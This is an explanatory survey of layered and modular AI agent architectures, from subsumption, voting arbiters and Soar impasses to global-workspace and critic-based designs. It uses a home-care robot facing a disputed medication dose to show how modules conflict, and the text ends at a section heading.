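# Layered and modular AI agents, and how their modules detect and reconcile conflicts

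## What does it mean to build an AI agent from layers and modules?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, such as a web browser or a kitchen, and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents use one trained model for everything between input and action. Others have separate parts for tasks such as interpreting camera images, deciding what to do next, and handling conversation. These parts can produce conflicting results, so the agent needs a way to detect and resolve the conflicts.

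A module is a part of an agent that has its own job and internal state, and that other parts can reach only through an interface. The interface is the set of messages that pass between two modules. A message can be a symbol, a sentence, a waypoint for a wheeled base or a vector of numbers. A design is loosely coupled if its modules exchange only a few defined messages, so that an engineer can change one module without rebuilding the others. A layer is a group of modules that share a level of abstraction, a time scale or a degree of authority, and it sits above or below other layers. A robot might have a bottom layer that corrects its balance many times a second and a top layer that revises the day's schedule once an hour.

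For example, a user might ask her home-care robot for her evening tablets. The evening compartment of the dispenser is open and empty, as it would be if she had already taken the dose, but she says she has not. She is distressed, and a double dose could harm her. This could go badly even if every module works correctly on the information it has, because their combined outputs still don't determine what the robot should do.

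### Three senses of "module"

Psychologists, programmers and people who study neural networks mean different things by "module". The psychological sense goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who proposed in 1983 that the mind handles perception and language with specialised faculties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor listed nine marks of such a faculty, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter, and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. He considered informational encapsulation the most important mark. An encapsulated system can draw only on its input and its own stored knowledge while processing that input, and not on anything else the person knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer.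 People still see the lines as unequal after measuring them.

A module's output is also restricted. A listener gets the meaning of a sentence but cannot access the earlier representations of sound and syntax that the brain built it from.

Both restrictions also apply to the robot. If its perception module is encapsulated, telling the robot that the user has not had her tablets does not change that module's output, much as measuring the lines with a ruler does not change how they look. And a planner that receives only the output "empty" cannot distinguish a clear view from a guess in bad light, unless the interface also carries a measure of confidence.

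Fodor applied modularity only to input systems. He thought that the central systems, which fix beliefs and choose actions, were not modular, whereas later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers extended modularity to the whole mind. His claim about perception is also disputed. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth form "ga" while they hear "ba" report hearing "da", which suggests that hearing is not encapsulated from vision. A defender of Fodor can answer that speech perception is one encapsulated system with two kinds of input. That answer is harder to give for the double flash illusion, in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, because no single system plausibly handles both flashes and beeps. Human perception may therefore be less encapsulated than Fodor thought, but an engineer can choose how much information a robot's perceptual modules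 share.

Programmers use "module" in a more practical sense. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas treated a module as an assignment of responsibility, a piece of work that one group can do with little need to consult the groups doing the rest. Such a module may leave no trace in the finished program, because, as Parnas pointed out, two designs with quite different modules could produce identical running code. His modules concern who can change which parts of a system, rather than how information flows in a working mind, as Fodor's do.

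Researchers who look inside trained neural networks use "module" to mean a cluster of functions that they find after training and that nobody defined in advance.

The modules of a modular agent are replaceable parts in the programmer's sense. Many are also encapsulated, because a narrow interface restricts what gets in as well as what gets out. Many of the other properties on Fodor's list are unnecessary. In *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bryson remarks that whether a faculty is innate does not affect how it computes. Her own test is whether each module has its own specialised representation. Modules that represent the world differently will have trouble using one another's knowledge directly.

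### Strong links inside, weak links between

Herbert Simon made the best-known general argument for building things this way in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, though not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, walls between rooms that insulate well, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room even out after several hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

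For cubicles of equal heat capacity, the temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ is the heat that flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. The coefficient is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. If one writes the coefficients as a matrix and lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks stays below some small number ε. Simon drew two propositions from this. In the short run each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so that one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building and separate readings for the cubicles become superfluous.

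By analogy, this second proposition supports a narrow interface between modules. A perception module has to work out many details, such as which edge belongs to the dispenser and which is a shadow. If it does this much faster than the planner revises its plans, the planner doesn't need the pixels, only a summary like the thermometer reading, such as "compartment empty, confidence 0.9."

Simon used a parable to argue for the advantage of such systems. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts each, and each time they add a part there is a probability p that the telephone interrupts them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has 111 assemblies to complete, but an interruption destroys only the one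 he is working on. With p = 0.01, Tempus finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million, while Hora finishes a subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact count of the expected steps gives a figure closer to 2,000. Four decades later, in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) used mutation, crossover and natural selection to explain why all multicelled organisms appear to have this structure.

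Parnas comes closer to the question of repair with a small design exercise. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of the words in each line, and lists the results alphabetically. One version makes each processing step a module: input, rotation, alphabetising, output. In the other, each module hides a design decision from the rest, so only one module depends on how the computer stores the lines. Parnas then considered changes that programmers would probably want later. A new input format affects one module in either version. A new way of packing characters into memory means rewriting every module in the first version but only one in the second. However, the second version is slower if implemented naively, because it spends much of its time on calls between modules.

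Parnas argued from one small program, which a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he offered part of the argument (that the second version is easier to understand) as a subjective judgement. Still, the argument applies fairly well to the robot. Suppose the maker wants a better vision model. If the planner depends only on whether the compartment is full, empty or uncertain, the maker can replace the model without changing the planner, but if the planner has come to rely on the old model's image coordinates, the maker has to rebuild the planner as well. Clear interfaces also make repair easier, because an engineer can read the messages at each one and find out which module went wrong first.

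Parnas also warned against confusing good modules with good layers. A program is hierarchical if its upper parts depend on its lower parts and not the reverse. This brings a separate benefit, because the lower levels remain useful if the upper ones are removed. For example, a robot that loses its scheduling layer should still be able to steer around furniture.

Weak links between modules can still have large effects. In *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, Watson and Pollack point out that one subsystem can be strongly sensitive to small changes in another despite sparse connections between them, and they object to treating such connections as unimportant. A car's engine, for example, is a complex module with a small interface, yet the car depends on it. In the tablet case, perception passes a single item to planning, whether she has had the dose, and almost everything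 the robot does next depends on it. Loose coupling limits how much an engineer has to rebuild, but it doesn't limit the harm that one wrong message can do.

### Where to make the cuts

The traditional way to divide a robot is by function. Gat (1998) writes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant view in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. Sensing turns raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world, planning turns the model and a goal into a plan, and execution carries out the plan. None of these systems produces behaviour by itself. The scheme looks much like Parnas's first version, which has one module per processing step, so its flexibility depends on how much detail the world model exposes.

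In *A robust layered control system for a mobile robot*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) divided the robot by behaviour instead. Each layer links sensing to action and achieves its own task. The layers are made of simple modules that run without a common clock and communicate over low-bandwidth channels. A higher layer can suppress the outputs of a lower one, which continues to function. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) later described the parts as parallel producers of activity that interact directly with the world and only a little with each other.

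How a robot is divided affects where a disagreement shows up. In a robot divided by function, it shows up in the world model, where the camera and the user supply contradictory values for the evening dose. A robot divided by behaviour may have no entry for the dose. If one behaviour fetches things on request and another keeps the arm away from medicine when a compartment is empty, the conflict first appears when both send commands to the arm. Bryson's survey reports that simple, autonomous modules tend to interfere with each other in this way, and that most modular systems therefore acquired some form of arbitration, a rule or process that decides which module's output takes effect. Many later designs combine the two divisions by putting a planner on top of a set of behaviours.

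### What goes in and what comes out

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) describes an agent's architecture as specifying which modules exist, how they connect, and what their inputs and outputs are, while leaving open the algorithms inside them. One can describe the tablet robot's five main modules at that level.

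The perception module takes in sensor data and puts out estimates of the present situation, such as an empty evening compartment and a woman standing by the table. The planning module, or planner, takes in a goal and those estimates, and puts out subgoals or a sequence of actions: go to the cupboard, take out the tablets, bring them with a glass of water. (A further module, the executor, turns each step into motor commands.)

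The language module converts words into instructions or claims in a form that other modules can use. It also turns the robot's internal state into sentences.

The affect module takes in events and the agent's goals, rates how much each event matters to those goals, and outputs changes to attention, memory or action. Here it would rate the user's distress highly and shift attention from the schedule to her. It can do this whether or not the robot feels anything. The ethics module takes in a proposed action and its circumstances, and classifies the action as permitted, required or forbidden, regardless of whether it would achieve the goal.

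### Four kinds of conflict

Two modules conflict when their outputs cannot both be true, both be carried out or both be obeyed. The tablet case can include conflicts over facts, predictions, actions and norms.

The conflict over facts seems the plainest, but it depends on what the language module outputs. "The dose is gone because she took it" and "she says she did not take it" can both be true, since people forget. The modules conflict only if the language module passes on her statement as a claim about the tablets, without attributing it to her. Keeping the attribution removes the contradiction, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give her statement against the camera's evidence.

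Modules can agree about the present but make conflicting predictions. Suppose the planner proposes to phone a pharmacist and predicts that the user will stay in her chair until the answer comes. The perception module, which is tracking her movements, starts from the same facts but predicts that she will reach the medicine cupboard within a minute, so at most one of the predictions will come true.

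Modules can conflict over actions even when they contain the same beliefs. For example, the planner may send the robot to the hallway telephone while the affect module directs it to stay beside her. Either action would be reasonable, but the robot cannot do both at once.

In a conflict over norms, the modules produce demands that the robot cannot satisfy at the same time. The language module passes on an instruction from an adult who has a say over her own medicine, and the ethics module forbids handing over a dose that might be the second of the evening. This conflict would remain even if the modules assigned the same probabilities, as long as there was some real chance of a double dose.

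The four can depend on each other. If the robot finds the missing tablets under the table, that resolves the conflict over facts and probably removes the prohibition too, since the prohibition was based on the risk of a second dose. But giving the ethics module priority would only keep the robot's arm still, and would not establish where the tablets went.

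## How did earlier layered agents settle disputes between their parts?

The earliest layered robots settled disputes almost entirely by giving some modules priority over others. Later designs added votes, failure reports and pauses to deliberate. The designs differ in whether the agent ever detects that its parts disagreed.

### Subsumption

In Brooks's subsumption architecture, wires carry messages from one module's output to another's input, and a designer can attach an extra wire at either end. A signal on an extra wire at an output inhibits that output, so any message the module sends there within a fixed time is lost. A signal on an extra wire at an input suppresses the usual messages, blocking them and taking their place. The module whose messages are lost gets no notice. Modules don't acknowledge messages or share memory, and *A robust layered control system for a mobile robot* reports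 that messages are often lost in normal operation.

Brooks tried the scheme on a wheeled robot with three layers, later called Allen. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching things. It treats each obstacle the sonars detect as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and it adds these forces together. If the total is large, a module called Runaway sends a command to turn and move away. Another module, Collide, halts the robot whenever something is directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen stays still in an empty space until something approaches, and two people can herd it through a doorway.

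The middle layer makes the robot wander. Its Wander module produces a new heading about every ten seconds, and its Avoid module adds that heading, as an attractive force, to the repulsive force from the bottom layer. The resulting command usually points roughly in the intended direction but steers the robot around obstacles. It suppresses Runaway's command at the input of the module that turns the robot. The top layer looks for distant open floor and sends headings towards it, which suppress Wander's random ones. While it is looking, it also inhibits Wander to keep the robot in place.

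If the top layer's heading points at a chair, suppression removes the random heading, vector addition turns the chosen heading away from the chair, and the robot goes around it. The Runaway module may still be sending a command to retreat, but it no longer reaches the wheels. The design keeps the conflict from showing in the robot's movement, and no module detects it.

This fails when two modules hold incompatible information about the room. A sonar error sometimes led the top layer to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot would drive toward the wall until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. The remaining force was then too small for Avoid to issue a heading, so the robot stood still. The bottom layer had correct readings of the wall while the top layer wrongly registered open space, but nothing compared the two. After the robot had been idle for a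 few seconds, a module called Whenlook started a new search for open floor, which got the robot moving again. Whenlook detects idleness, which is a symptom of the conflict, so it would respond the same way to a robot that had finished its trip. If the sonar error recurred, the new search could also pick the same impossible goal.

### Voting

When one module suppresses another, the agent loses the suppressed module's second choice as well as its first, even though the second might have worked for every module. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes an alternative, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which each module votes on every available action and a central arbiter picks one. Researchers used it on Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles, among others.

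For steering, each module gives every possible turn a vote vᵢ(a) between −1 and +1. Each module also has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The arbiter computes

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

for each turn a and looks for the highest total. The figures below are invented, for a vehicle with obstacles to its far left and slightly to its right.

| | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
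|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance (weight 0.75) | −1.0 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Goal seeking (weight 0.25) | −0.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Weighted total | −0.85 | +0.70 | +0.40 | −0.70 | +0.55 |

Soft left wins, although neither module ranked it first. An arbiter that averaged the modules' favourite commands, hard right and straight, would choose soft right, where there is an obstacle. Rosenblatt therefore presents never having to average commands as an advantage.

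The real arbiter uses more closely spaced turns. It smooths the totals across neighbouring turns and fits a curve around the peak, so the vehicle can steer at an angle between two listed turns.

The user sets the weights. In tests with obstacle avoidance and goal seeking, the vehicle reached its goals without hitting anything, both with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This is some evidence that the method tolerates rough settings, but individual decisions can still change. In the table, the second pair of weights would make hard right win by 0.82 to 0.76.

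The arbiter could detect a conflict, since the votes on hard right differ by 1.8, but it keeps only the total. Two modules that both voted +0.55 would have produced the same total. A designer who wanted a warning could have the arbiter report large differences as well as totals.

A weighted total also gives no module a veto. If the goal-seeking weight is high enough, the vehicle may take a turn that obstacle avoidance has scored −1. Speed control in the same architecture uses a different rule. Each speed module proposes the highest speed that satisfies its own constraint, such as not tipping over in a bend, and the arbiter takes the lowest of these. Any module can therefore hold the speed down, and the others can't raise it, even together. In the tablet robot, other modules could outvote a prohibition on a double dose if it worked like a steering vote, but not if it worked like a speed limit.

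Modules can vote at different rates, and the arbiter uses the latest vote from each. An obstacle module might vote ten times a second while a route planner votes once every ten seconds, so some apparent disagreement may come from a vote cast before the situation changed. *DAMN* also allows modules to rate how useful possible states of the world would be, instead of voting on actions. Modules can then disagree about where the vehicle should end up without each working out how to steer there.

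### Robots that can tell when they have failed

Gat traces the three-layer robot to James Firby's 1989 thesis, which introduced Reactive Action Packages, a system for carrying out plans. The bottom layer, the controller, runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall, and stores almost nothing in memory. The middle layer, the sequencer, selects which loop to run and keeps a record of what has happened so far. The top layer, the deliberator, does the slow work, mostly planning, and makes predictions about the future.

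Stored information causes errors when it no longer matches the world. After a wrong turn, for example, a robot may carry out the next step of its plan in the wrong corridor. Gat's remedy is cognizant failure, which means that designers should build routines that detect every failure, since nobody can build one that never fails. When the controller detects a failure, the sequencer can try another routine or, if it needs a new route, call the deliberator to plan one.

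For example, Gat describes a small cylindrical robot, Alfred, that followed walls by measuring its distance from them with a sonar on its side. At a shallow angle, sound bounces off a smooth wall and doesn't return to the sonar, so the wall seems far away. A naive routine would then steer the robot into the wall. Alfred's routine compared each reading with the last known distance and discarded any that was much larger. The robot steered by its heading at the last valid reading, and stopped if it travelled more than two metres without another.

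This routine does check for conflict between a memory and a sensor. It favours the memory for two metres and then rejects both. But an open doorway produces the same kind of reading as a bad echo, and in that case the sensor's reading is correct. The rule limits how long Alfred can act on a mistake, but it doesn't determine which source is wrong.

Alfred could sometimes settle an uncertainty by acting. Its wall-finding routine drove it up to the nearest object, which might have been a box. The sequencer then had the robot try to follow the object for two metres, which would work only if the object was a wall. In the tablet case, the equivalent would be to look under the table before deciding whether to believe the camera or the user.

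The next layer up settled other disputes because the lower one had no basis for choosing. The controller turned the robot right if an obstacle was on the left, but it had no rule for an obstacle straight ahead. In that case, the sequencing code turned the robot one way and then the other, through wider and wider angles, until it could move forward.

At a 1993 robot contest, Alfred came second in one event and was the only robot to complete the other, which involved finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. People had to tell Alfred when the coffeepot was near. One person wrote all of Alfred's contest code in three days. This is fairly good evidence that the layers make a robot easy to program, but it doesn't measure how many failures the routines missed.

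Cognizant failure also depends on how the designer defines success. If a grasping routine counts as successful whenever the gripper closes on something, it will report success even when the gripper is holding the wrong bottle. Two modules can also each work properly while relying on incompatible beliefs, so neither reports a failure. Researchers have since measured how often this happens between the planners and executors of current robots.

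Designers of three-layer robots also differed about which layer should be in control. In 3T, the deliberator passes a plan to the sequencer. In ATLANTIS, Gat's version, the sequencer controls the deliberator and queries it when needed. A plan in ATLANTIS is therefore closer to advice, which suits a robot whose sequencer has more recent information than its deliberator.

### Soar and its impasses

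Soar is a cognitive architecture, which means it provides fixed machinery for memory, choice and learning, and a programmer adds the knowledge for a task. Its design centers on impasses, which are points where the program's knowledge doesn't determine what to do next. In *Soar*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) wrote that all goals arise to cope with impasses.

Soar describes the current situation in working memory, a store of short facts such as "block A is on the table". Rules test working memory, and all the rules whose conditions hold fire in parallel. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) points out that Soar chooses among operators, not rules. An operator is a possible step, either internal, like adding two numbers, or external, like moving forward. Some rules propose operators, some evaluate them, and others carry out the one Soar selects.

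Rules express these evaluations as preferences. A rule can make an operator a candidate by marking it as acceptable. Rules can also reject a candidate, mark it as best or worst, rank it above or below another, or mark it as indifferent, so that a random choice will do. Two stronger preferences are to require an operator, meaning that the goal cannot be achieved without it, and to prohibit one, meaning that the goal cannot be achieved with it. Separate rules create these preferences independently, so the preferences may well be inconsistent.

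The Soar manual describes operator selection in eight steps. Soar first looks for required operators. If there is exactly one and no rule prohibits it, Soar selects it immediately. If there are none, Soar collects the acceptable candidates, then removes those that are prohibited, those that are rejected, and those that rank below another candidate, in that order. If any of the rest are marked best, it keeps only those. It then removes any marked worst, unless that would leave none. Finally, if the remaining candidates are marked as indifferent to one another, it picks one. Soar stops early if a filter leaves only one candidate. An impasse occurs if the steps don't produce a winner or if Soar cannot apply the winner immediately.

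| Impasse | When it arises | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The preferences don't distinguish between the remaining candidates | A preference that favours one, removes the others or makes them indifferent |
| Conflict | A ranks above B, and B ranks above A | Requiring one, or rejecting or prohibiting the alternatives |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two operators, or both require and prohibit one | Withdrawing all but one of the clashing preferences |
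| No change (state) | No acceptable operator is available | Proposing one |
| No change (operator) | Soar has selected an operator but cannot apply it at once | Rules that apply it, or a change that favours another operator |

Only the conflict and constraint-failure impasses arise from conflicting outputs. A tie usually means that the program lacks a reason to choose, and a no-change impasse means that it lacks a proposal for what to do or a method for doing it. Soar handles every impasse by opening a substate, a separate space for reasoning with a description of what went wrong and access to all the facts in the state above. Soar selects operators in the substate by the same procedure, so it can reach another impasse there and open a further substate below.

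In Laird's example, a robot in a hallway has the goal of reaching the bedroom, and its rules propose going to one of two adjacent rooms, the kitchen or the living room. Both operators are acceptable, and no rule requires, prohibits, rejects or ranks either one, so both pass all the filters. They fail the last check because no rule has marked them as indifferent, so Soar registers a tie.

In the substate, Soar uses its internal model of the operator to simulate going to the kitchen and finds no way from there to the bedroom. It then simulates going to the living room, which has a door to the bedroom. A rule uses these results to create a new preference in the original state that ranks the living room above the kitchen. Soar repeats the choice, the ranking filter removes the kitchen, and the robot sets off for the living room. Soar then deletes the substate and its contents but keeps the new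 preference.

It also learns from the episode, by a process called chunking. As Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning* explains, Soar records each rule that fires along with the facts that matched it. It traces the new preference back through these records to the facts that came from outside the substate, which here would be the goal, the two proposed moves and the doors between the rooms. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. Soar replaces particular names with variables where it can, so the rule may also apply to similar rooms. The next time the robot faces such a choice, the rule fires with all the others and no tie occurs.

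The learned rule can only be as good as the reasoning behind it. Laird says that the current version of chunking ensures that a rule is correct relative to the processing in the substate, but the rule can still be wrong about the house. If the map shows a door that somebody has since bricked up, chunking stores the bad decision as a rule, and the robot then repeats it without the pause in which it might have looked again.

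Soar can also drop an impasse that no longer matters. In the manual's example, an agent is deciding which of two blocks to move when a child throws one out the window. The new input makes the choice irrelevant, so Soar deletes the substate and learns nothing from it.

Which conflicts this procedure detects depends on how the programmer has expressed them. Suppose the user's request makes "hand over the tablets" acceptable and best, while an ethics rule prohibits it. Soar filters out prohibited operators before it considers which candidates are best, so it removes the action and continues with the remaining candidates without an impasse. If the request creates a "require" preference instead, the same prohibition causes a constraint failure.

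Adding more preferences cannot resolve that constraint failure, but new facts might. Soar withdraws a preference when the conditions of the rule that created it stop holding, so finding the missing tablets would remove the prohibition. This is closer to reconciliation than anything in subsumption or voting, because a change in the agent's beliefs resolves the conflict by changing its preferences.

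In Soar, contradictory beliefs do not cause an impasse by themselves. Working memory can hold two values for the same attribute, such as "dose: taken" and "dose: not taken". Soar reacts only if the programmer has written a rule to detect such a pair, or if the two beliefs happen to produce conflicting preferences.

### Competition for attention

Other architectures settle disputes by competition and have no separate procedure for unresolved cases. One is ACT-R, a long-established model of human cognition. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), the contents of a few small buffers determine which of ACT-R's rules match, the matching rules compete, and the selected rule changes a buffer, calls on a module or starts an action.

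The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain human consciousness. In his theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain without our being aware of them. They compete for access to a workspace of very limited capacity, and the content that gets in becomes available to all the other processes. Baars identifies this broadcast with consciousness, but an engineer can use the mechanism without accepting that claim.

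Stan Franklin and his colleagues at the University of Memphis built the theory into a software architecture called LIDA, which runs through a cycle several times a second. It first updates a model of the current situation from the senses and memory. Small programs called attention codelets then search this model, each for its own kind of content, such as a threat or something unexpected. A codelet that finds a match forms a coalition, a bundle of related content with a numerical activation level. The coalitions compete, the one with the highest activation wins, and LIDA broadcasts the winner's content to the other modules. Procedural memory responds with actions that suit the content, and a separate mechanism selects one. The broadcast also updates LIDA's memories.

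In the tablet case, there might be one coalition for the user's distress, one for the empty compartment and one for her statement that she has not had the dose. If the distress has the highest activation, the robot turns to her, which is probably sensible, and the other two coalitions lose without being compared. Her statement may win the next cycle, and the empty compartment the one after that. Each broadcast makes sense on its own, but the robot could alternate between them indefinitely, because winning depends on activation, which measures how much a content matters rather than whether it fits with the rest.

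Baars held that conscious content must be internally consistent. For example, people see an ambiguous drawing of a cube in one orientation or the other, never both at once. But this consistency comes from temporarily excluding one interpretation, much as suppression excludes a command. It applies only to what is in the workspace at a given moment, not to what was there a second ago or what failed to get in.

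Broadcasting makes conflicts easier to find because a statement sent to every module also reaches the one with contrary evidence. A designer could add a codelet that searches for contradictions and forms a coalition whenever it finds one. The codelet would detect the conflict, and the workspace would only direct the whole agent's attention to it.

IDA, an earlier program that Franklin's group developed for the US Navy to find new postings for sailors, had a similar mechanism for choosing actions. It followed William James's account of voluntary decisions. One codelet would propose a posting and a timer would start. Other codelets could object or propose an alternative, and the program went ahead if no objection reached the workspace in time. It could therefore detect a dispute over what to do, as long as somebody had written the codelet that would object.

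### Where hand-written rules ran out

All these designs rely on choices made in advance, such as which way a suppressing wire runs or how much weight a vote carries. Gat quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption and found that a low-level behaviour sometimes ought to override a higher one, which the wiring did not allow for. They also found that upper layers interfered so much with the internal workings of lower ones that a small change at the bottom could require redesigning the whole controller. If so, the layers were less independent than they looked. Gat, who had built a competing architecture, thought subsumption had reached its limit with Herbert, a robot built to collect soda cans from offices. He knew of no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake.

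Soar has a different problem of scale because its preferences are not automatically transitive. If A is indifferent to B and B to C, Soar doesn't infer that A is indifferent to C. A programmer who compared operators pair by pair would need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n operators, which is 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. General rules greatly reduce this number, since a single rule that favours rooms nearer the goal covers every pair of rooms, but the programmer has to foresee which feature will matter.

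Learning helps somewhat. Besides chunking, Soar can adjust numerical preferences based on the rewards that follow its choices. Laird notes that these numbers affect the choice only when the other preferences are insufficient, so a hand-written rule against collisions stays in force while the robot learns the rest. More recently, *NL2GenSym* (2025) used large language models to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules. This could make rules much easier to produce, but more rules also means more chances for contradiction, and only some contradictions would trigger an impasse in Soar.

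In Rosenblatt's architecture and in Soar, arbitration also depends on a shared vocabulary. Rosenblatt's arbiter can add votes because every steering module votes on the same list of turns, and Soar can detect a conflict because the conflicting preferences name the same operator. An agent assembled from separately trained parts may have no such vocabulary. If its vision model outputs a vector and its language model outputs a sentence, it needs a way to compare the two before it can apply any of these rules.

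## Which designs combine perception, planning, language, affect and ethics?

Few designs include all five modules that the home-care robot needs. A designer can name a faculty without building a module for it, so a list of faculties is less useful than knowing what messages the modules exchange, what detects disagreements between them, and which one makes the final decision.

### An alarm that can interrupt everything

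The philosopher Aaron Sloman began with the problem of interruption. In *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (1998), he considered an agent with many independent, changing motives in a world it can only partly predict. He proposed combining reactive, deliberative and self-monitoring mechanisms with one or more global alarm systems. Over the following years, he and his colleagues developed this proposal into H-CogAff, a detailed design for human-like cognition and affect.

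The reactive layer of H-CogAff responds to patterns without comparing alternatives. The deliberative layer describes possible futures and chooses among them. The self-monitoring layer watches the other two and can partly redirect them, for instance when the agent keeps returning to the same worry. All three run at once, and each has its own way of perceiving the world. The reactive layer might register a shape approaching fast, while the deliberative layer registers a neighbour on a bicycle. Because the layers don't share a single perception module, two of them can disagree about what is in front of the agent.

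The alarm system takes input from every part of the agent and can send signals to every part. It matches patterns quickly and crudely, and when it finds a match it can make the agent freeze, flee or attend to something else. Sloman used this to explain emotions without a separate emotion module. Being startled is an alarm set off by a present event, and apprehension is one set off by the thought of a future event. In grief, a motive keeps breaking into the agent's attention even though the self-monitoring layer tries to keep it out. Sloman thought an agent with limited time to think needs interrupts, but he disputed the popular claim that intelligence requires emotion.

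A filter protects the deliberative layer. A motive gets through only if its insistence exceeds a threshold, which can rise when the agent is busy with something urgent. In the tablet case, the user's distress would probably set off the alarm and pass the filter, while the empty compartment might not. Like activation in LIDA, the alarm tracks urgency, not contradiction. The self-monitoring layer could compare her statement with the camera's evidence, but designers would have to give it a method. That layer would also have to contain the ethical standards the agent uses to judge its own conduct.

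No part of H-CogAff has guaranteed control. This makes the design a plausible model of people, who can lose control of their thoughts, but it is a drawback in a robot that handles medicine.

Ian Wright built part of H-CogAff in the 1990s as MINDER1, a simulated agent that looks after small robots in a nursery. Its motives compete because the robots run low on charge and fall into ditches. MINDER1 showed that insistent motives could disrupt the agent's attention, much as the theory predicts. It had no language or ethics module, and its world was far simpler than a kitchen. The full H-CogAff design is still a specification.

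### Watching one's own thinking

In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed that many small, specialised parts of a mind detect problems. He called these parts critics. A critic recognises a type of problem, such as a plan that keeps failing. A selector then switches on the mental resources that suit the problem and switches off others. Minsky called each combination of active resources a "way to think", and he counted emotions among them. Anger, for example, speeds up decisions and switches off some of the usual caution.

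Minsky arranged these processes in six levels, from instinctive reactions up to reflection on one's own ideals, and critics on the upper levels examine the thinking on the levels below. A critic can therefore detect that two plans clash before either has failed, which Gat's failure-detecting robots could not do. Several critics may respond at once, and Minsky offered rules of thumb for handling this, such as describing the situation in more detail if too many respond, and looking for a cause if important resources conflict. These suggestions are sensible, but a programmer would still have to do most of the work of implementing them.

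Minsky's student Push Singh did some of that work in EM-ONE, the subject of his 2005 MIT thesis. EM-ONE has reactive, deliberative and reflective critics, which correspond to three of Minsky's six levels, and a library of commonsense stories that describe what characters do, say and think. Its critics use the stories to suggest actions, predict consequences and, when something goes wrong, find the fault in earlier critics' work. A separate set of critics identifies the kind of problem the program faces and selects which other critics to use. Singh tested EM-ONE on simulated robots that build tables and chairs together and sometimes misread each other's intentions. EM-ONE could trace this kind of conflict, which is over facts about another mind, to a mistaken assumption. But the simulation supplied symbolic descriptions instead of camera images, and a person had to write the stories and the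 critics.

Finding the faulty step is harder in a layered system because the error may lie in any layer, including the ones that look for errors. Bo Morgan's 2013 thesis at the same institute, *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems*, addresses this with software that automatically records which data and procedures produced each result. It keeps the same kind of records for the processes that analyse those records. In a demonstration with simulated building blocks, the program used them to find which part of its own thinking had led to a failure, and learned to plan differently. Similar records would show that the tablet robot's plan to hand over a dose depends on the user's statement and the prohibition depends on the empty compartment, so the robot could check those two beliefs. Morgan's demonstration involved neither affect nor ethics, though, and there was little need to judge whether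 a person's statement was true.

Large language models removed much of the need to write critics by hand. *Unified Mind Model* (Hu and Ying, 2025) describes an architecture, completed in March 2023, based on Baars's global workspace. Specialist modules handle perception, long-term memory, output and tools such as web search. A working memory gathers what is relevant to the current task into a structured prompt called a Thought. A language model called the Thought Stream reads the Thought and produces a decision and a plan. The specialists carry these out and return their results to the working memory for the next round.

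Two more modules, the Monitor and the Driver, sit above this loop. The Monitor observes the working memory and the Thought Stream and reports to the Driver, which manages the agent's goals, without going through the main line of thought. If the Thought Stream keeps planning to fetch tablets from an empty dispenser, the Monitor can report the lack of progress. The Driver can then change the goal by sending a control signal that the Thought Stream reads alongside the next Thought. This may at least stop the repeated planning.

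The modules exchange free text, which avoids incompatible vocabularies but can be ambiguous in ways that a vote cannot. The whole system also relies on language models, so if the Monitor uses the same model as the Thought Stream, it may well miss the same errors. The architecture has no ethics module, and Hu and Ying reduced motivation to automated goal management because human motivation was too complex to reproduce. They built MindOS, an engine that lets people create agents for particular tasks by describing each agent's personality, motivation and knowledge in ordinary language.

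### Feelings and morals in one score

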